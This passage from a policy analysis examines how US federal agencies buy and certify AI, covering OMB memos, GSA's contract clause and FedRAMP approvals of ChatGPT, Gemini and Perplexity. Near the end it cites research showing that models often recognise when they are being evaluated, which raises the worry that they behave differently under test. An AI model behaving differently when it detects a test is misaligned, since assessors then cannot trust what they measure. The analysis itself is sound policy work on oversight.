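The change was smaller than it sounds, as the title of Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* suggests. M-25-21, the new memo on using AI, combines the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact AI". The consulting firm ML Strategies describes this as AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, credit and employment. Agencies must still test it before deployment and complete an impact assessment. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, calls the new model more flexible and agency-driven, which if anything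 moves it further from central approval. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report every high-impact use individually. Under both administrations, OMB has regulated how AI is used and left each agency to judge its own uses.

The companion memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing. *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), an entry in the policy database AGORA, summarizes the memo's aims as competition, low cost, protection against dependence on one vendor, and better terms on privacy, data and intellectual property.

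GSA has since turned part of this policy into contract language. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (February 2026), applied to AI capabilities in general. In June GSA narrowed it to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The final version took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its own purchasing regulation before formal rulemaking. It applies when the government buys a language model, or a product built around one, and the model handles government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA also planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of ready-made contracts used by agencies across government.

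*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the policy lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft had tied suspension to performance issues. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model's output significantly more biased, weakens its safety guardrails, or makes it less accurate.

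This is a different approach to the problem that Hammond and stackArmor raised. Agencies share the contract terms, so each no longer has to negotiate its own right to test or to hear about changes, but they don't share test results. An agency without people who can evaluate a language model gains little from the right to evaluate one, and the clause doesn't define a passing result. The reporting duty would be useful under any system of shared evidence, because a test report on the summarizer covers only the version tested. However, the duty depends on the contractor noticing that its model has got worse.

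Reactions to the clause show how hard a common standard might be to write. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA's drafts had repeated the phrase. The final clause mostly drops it and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, to the change. She thought it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Assessors might well disagree about ideological content, though they can usually agree on whether a provider encrypts its data. If one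 office judged ideological content for the whole government, every agency would inherit its judgement.

### Buying a model and releasing one

Proposals for outside assessment of AI multiplied in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, cites FedRAMP directly.

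It concerns Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. If a participating developer's model passes a classified threshold, the government asks for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu would give the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and leave the final decision to agencies, "mirroring" FedRAMP. She adopts FedRAMP's separation of assessor and decision-maker but not its payment arrangement, since these centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

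To address the payment problem in AI auditing more generally, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees that companies opt into (*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). This would stop developers from choosing their own auditors the way cloud providers do under FedRAMP.

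Hammond and stackArmor wanted approval to be a condition of federal purchase. A company that failed would lose its federal customers but could still sell to everyone else. The risk of losing federal customers can be a strong incentive. Schoemaker notes that the government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, and that its cybersecurity framework became a standard well beyond its own suppliers. But only $3.3 billion of that went to AI in 2022, and a developer with a large commercial market could decide that federal approval was not worth the effort.

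Requiring a licence to release a model is a much stronger measure than a condition on federal purchases. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which the news site Transformer described in December 2026 and Congress has not passed, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model to anyone. FedRAMP's slow reviews kept products from agencies for years, but a slow licensing review would keep a model from everyone.

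OMB's reason for refusing is also a weaker argument against a licence. OMB could leave the judgement about context to agencies because each agency knows what it will do with the summarizer. A licensing body has no such user to defer to and has to consider what anyone might do with the model. It would therefore mainly assess the model's capabilities, which are the same wherever people use it.

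## What FedRAMP checks when the product is an AI model

AI remained subject to FedRAMP after OMB's refusal in March 2024. A chatbot sold over the internet is a cloud service, so it needs the same security approval as an email service, and in 2024 that meant a long wait. The government let some AI products move up the queue but added almost nothing to what FedRAMP checks in them.

### The 2024 framework

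President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required FedRAMP to prioritize generative AI. FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), released on 26 January, covered chat interfaces, tools that write and debug code, and image generators. Three services of each kind could move near the front of the queue. The review would stay the same and take about as long.

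To qualify, a provider had to report its model's score on at least one public benchmark, a standard set of test questions. FedRAMP planned to require a score in the top quarter of the benchmark's leaderboard. This was the closest FedRAMP came to testing AI models, but the provider chose the benchmark and could vouch for its own score, and a good score earned only a place in the queue. FedRAMP wrote that it did not certify the "nature or quality" of what a product does. It also seems not to have known the benchmarks well, since it listed HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as a test of "scientific reasoning".

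The final version, released in June 2024, dropped the benchmarks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP finalizes emerging technology prioritization framework*, FedRAMP conceded that they would soon be out of date. Providers would instead link to a model card, in which the developer describes a model's intended uses and limits. FedRAMP would use the card to confirm that the product was of the right kind. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) lists two other changes. Products that let other software call a model became a fourth category, which raised the expected number of places to twelve. Providers also needed an agency's consent before using its data for general AI training.

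Among eligible types of products, FedRAMP prioritized those with the most demand. Its *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) required an applicant to have three points. A product earned one point for each current agency customer, half a point for each FedRAMP-approved service that used it, and a quarter point for each potential customer. Accuracy earned no points, so an inaccurate chatbot would have ranked ahead of an accurate one if it had more customers.

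FedRAMP took the framework down on 28 January 2025, after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Agencies were already getting AI through approved cloud companies. OpenAI sold its models through Microsoft, and Anthropic worked with Amazon and Palantir. Those approvals didn't cover accuracy either. Conrad, FedRAMP's former acting director, said in FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* (2025) that when an accounting system is reviewed, "FedRAMP is not evaluating if one plus one equals two".

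### The August 2025 criteria

According to GSA, the council of agencies' chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP on 12 August 2025 to prioritize AI again. Six days later, FedRAMP began prioritizing chatbots meant for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service must meet all five criteria in FedRAMP (2025).

| Criterion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Single sign-on, automated account set-up, access based on a user's role, and real-time analytics | Security, mainly control of accounts |
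| Customer data stay separate and protected, and nothing a model learns from them leaves the customer's environment without permission | Data protection |
| Demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the chief information officers' council | Demand |
| Availability through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule | Purchasing terms |
| Ability to meet the requirements of the 20x route within two months | Security |

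None of these five criteria tests a model's accuracy, bias or behaviour, and FedRAMP no longer even asks for a model card. A chatbot that got a quarter of its answers wrong could meet all five. The 20x review that follows measures security, so it doesn't test these qualities either.

The security review still matters a great deal for a chatbot, since staff will paste case notes and draft contracts into it. GSA told FedScoop that FedRAMP's protection extends to federal information after software has converted it into the units a model processes. But the benefits office can't learn from the review how often a summarizer omits a diagnosis. FedRAMP told its board in December 2025 that agencies need "the right kind of information to make an assessment" of their own uses. The authorization package contains only part of the information the benefits office needs. The GSA official who described the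 effort as getting "trusted AI tools" into use made this gap easier to overlook.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity

ChatGPT Enterprise became the first prioritized service on 2 September 2025. Priority removed the need for a sponsor, a role OpenAI had once discussed with the foreign aid agency USAID, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. OpenAI planned to get its low-level approval by early November. FedRAMP dates the certification to 9 January 2026, so the process took four months instead of two. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November probably caused part of the delay.

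The moderate-level approval came on 27 April, which opened ChatGPT to more sensitive unclassified work. OpenAI (2026) told agencies they could reuse its security evidence "without starting from scratch", subject to their own authorization decisions.

Google's Gemini for Government followed ChatGPT, gaining approval at the low level on 21 January 2026. Google Cloud says this approval covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity. It applies to a bundle of services that includes the AI, a data analysis product and file storage. Google had already obtained approval at the high level for the Gemini app and the Gemini features in its Workspace office software, as Hin, a Google product manager, and colleagues announced. Products built on the same family of models can hold approvals at opposite ends of the scale because FedRAMP rates the service around the model.

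Perplexity, an AI search company, is a more awkward case. FedScoop reported that it was the second company to receive priority and that its platform answers questions using models from other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Perplexity's FedRAMP Marketplace entry, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, showed a low-level certification as of 1 February 2026. By early November, Perplexity had the first full Class C certification under the new rules, which according to Will allows GSA and the Agriculture Department to use it. Anthropic had only begun the 20x process for its own product.

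### What happened when GPT-5.6 arrived

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, to the public on 9 July 2026. Until then, only about 20 vetted partners had access. The Commerce Department cleared the wider release after weeks of government testing, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). FedRAMP did not make that decision, and permission to release a model doesn't show that it suits a particular agency's work.

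OpenAI released its advanced models to federal customers one day after releasing them to the public, a company spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. OpenAI offered them under ChatGPT Enterprise's existing certification. By late July, several of the models were available to all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services.

This was possible because FedRAMP certifies the cloud service and treats the model as one part of it. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), adding a model to an approved AI service is an "adaptive" change, as long as it doesn't expose federal data to new services. The provider must notify customers within 10 business days after finishing the change and describe any new risks it has found. Training a model on federal data or sending that data to a new outside service is a "transformative"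 change, which requires 30 business days' advance notice. Providers could adopt these rules from 4 July 2026, and existing certifications must follow them from January 2027. OpenAI had said in April that it would use the notification process to expand its government service.

Under the older procedure in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, now kept only for reference, an agency's authorizing official had to review and approve even an adaptive change, and an assessor normally tested it afterwards. FedRAMP's *Delivering significant change* (2026) explains that notification replaced approval so that agencies would get new capabilities "without undue delay". This is a reasonable trade from a security standpoint, because a new model that runs on the same servers under the same access rules doesn't change where the data go, and waiting months for permission would leave agencies with obsolete models.

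This trade-off is worse for anyone who has tested the model's work. Suppose the benefits office spent June checking a summarizer built on GPT-5.5 against 500 claims files. If the vendor switches to GPT-5.6 in July, the new model may be better on average but worse at reading handwritten forms. The formal notice could arrive two weeks after the switch. The office may also be unable to return to the old model, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* rules out "legacy models" in the government version.

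Two other reporting duties help only a little. Providers must now publish quarterly reports that list transformative changes, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, but a new model usually won't count as one. GSA's contract clause, in force since October, requires notice when a model becomes materially less accurate or more biased, but a model that improves on average while getting worse on handwritten forms might not trigger it.

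The same month, OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced of the three, were involved in a security incident that compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Waterman, FedRAMP's director, responded on 23 July by warning companies with poor security practices, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". He was discussing vendors who say they lack the resources to fix dangerous flaws within days, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). FedRAMP expects providers to deal with serious flaws in internet-facing systems within two to four days. This deadline is a sensible response to attackers who use AI, but it doesn't address what a certified model might do. Neither outlet reported that Waterman announced any new check on models.

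### Comparing cloud security and AI part by part

FedRAMP's process works about as well for checking the security of an AI service as it does for email. It is much less clear that the process could verify how a model behaves, which Hammond's and stackArmor's proposals would have required.

A cloud service keeps its certification as its parts change, but an approval of how an AI model behaves would have to name the model version and the settings that shape its answers. For example, the government version of ChatGPT searches OpenAI's stored copy of the web, so it may give an older answer than a version that searches live pages. An approval of Perplexity would have to name each outside model it uses. With these additions, a defined boundary fits AI well enough.

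FedRAMP's approach fails for AI because it relies on agreed requirements, which security has but accuracy and bias still lack. FedRAMP's attempt to use benchmarks lasted five months. Better benchmarks would not have been enough, because an AI model's test score can be a poor guide to what happens when people use it.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group without them. The models dated from 2024 and the participants were members of the public, so a trained claims examiner with a current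 model might do far better. But the models' own scores did not predict the result, which emerged only in a test with users.

Models can also recognize tests. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This gives an assessor reason to worry that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, though it doesn't prove that this happens. Checking encryption raises no closely comparable concern. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use.

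An independent assessor is still worth having, but FedRAMP's version would need changes. Cloud assessors know security, but few would know what a veteran's claim summary must contain. The companies they assess also pay their fees. FedRAMP avoided the payment problem by assessing its first prioritized AI services itself, and Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists FedRAMP as the "independent assessor" of Gemini for Government. However, FedRAMP then certified a service based on its own assessment while telling its board that it was supporting rapid adoption of such tools across government. A separate public body could more easily report unfavorable results.

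FedRAMP's process for handling product changes also suits AI models, with some adjustments. Notifying customers is better than making every new model wait for approval, but for AI the notice has to come before the change. Agencies would need the old model to remain available for a few weeks while they rerun their own tests on the new one. Providers would have to pay to run two models at once. The overlap would matter only for sensitive uses, and an agency that uses a chatbot to draft emails can reasonably take the new model on the first day.

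Agencies can reuse security evidence and facts about the model that are the same for every agency, but not a finding that the model is good enough, because that depends on the use. The 2022 Act's presumption of adequacy should therefore not extend to accuracy tests.

Agencies could still share test methods and compare results, possibly through USAi, a platform GSA launched in August 2025. USAi lets agencies try models from different vendors side by side before they buy, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). GSA describes dashboards for tracking performance but no way for one agency to see another's results.

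Even the reuse of security approvals is hard to measure for AI so far. The Marketplace has recorded one agency authorization for ChatGPT, and its entry for *Gemini for Government* shows two. FedRAMP says these figures understate actual use, but the new quarterly reports must list every agency that directly uses a service, which should eventually give FedRAMP a proper count.
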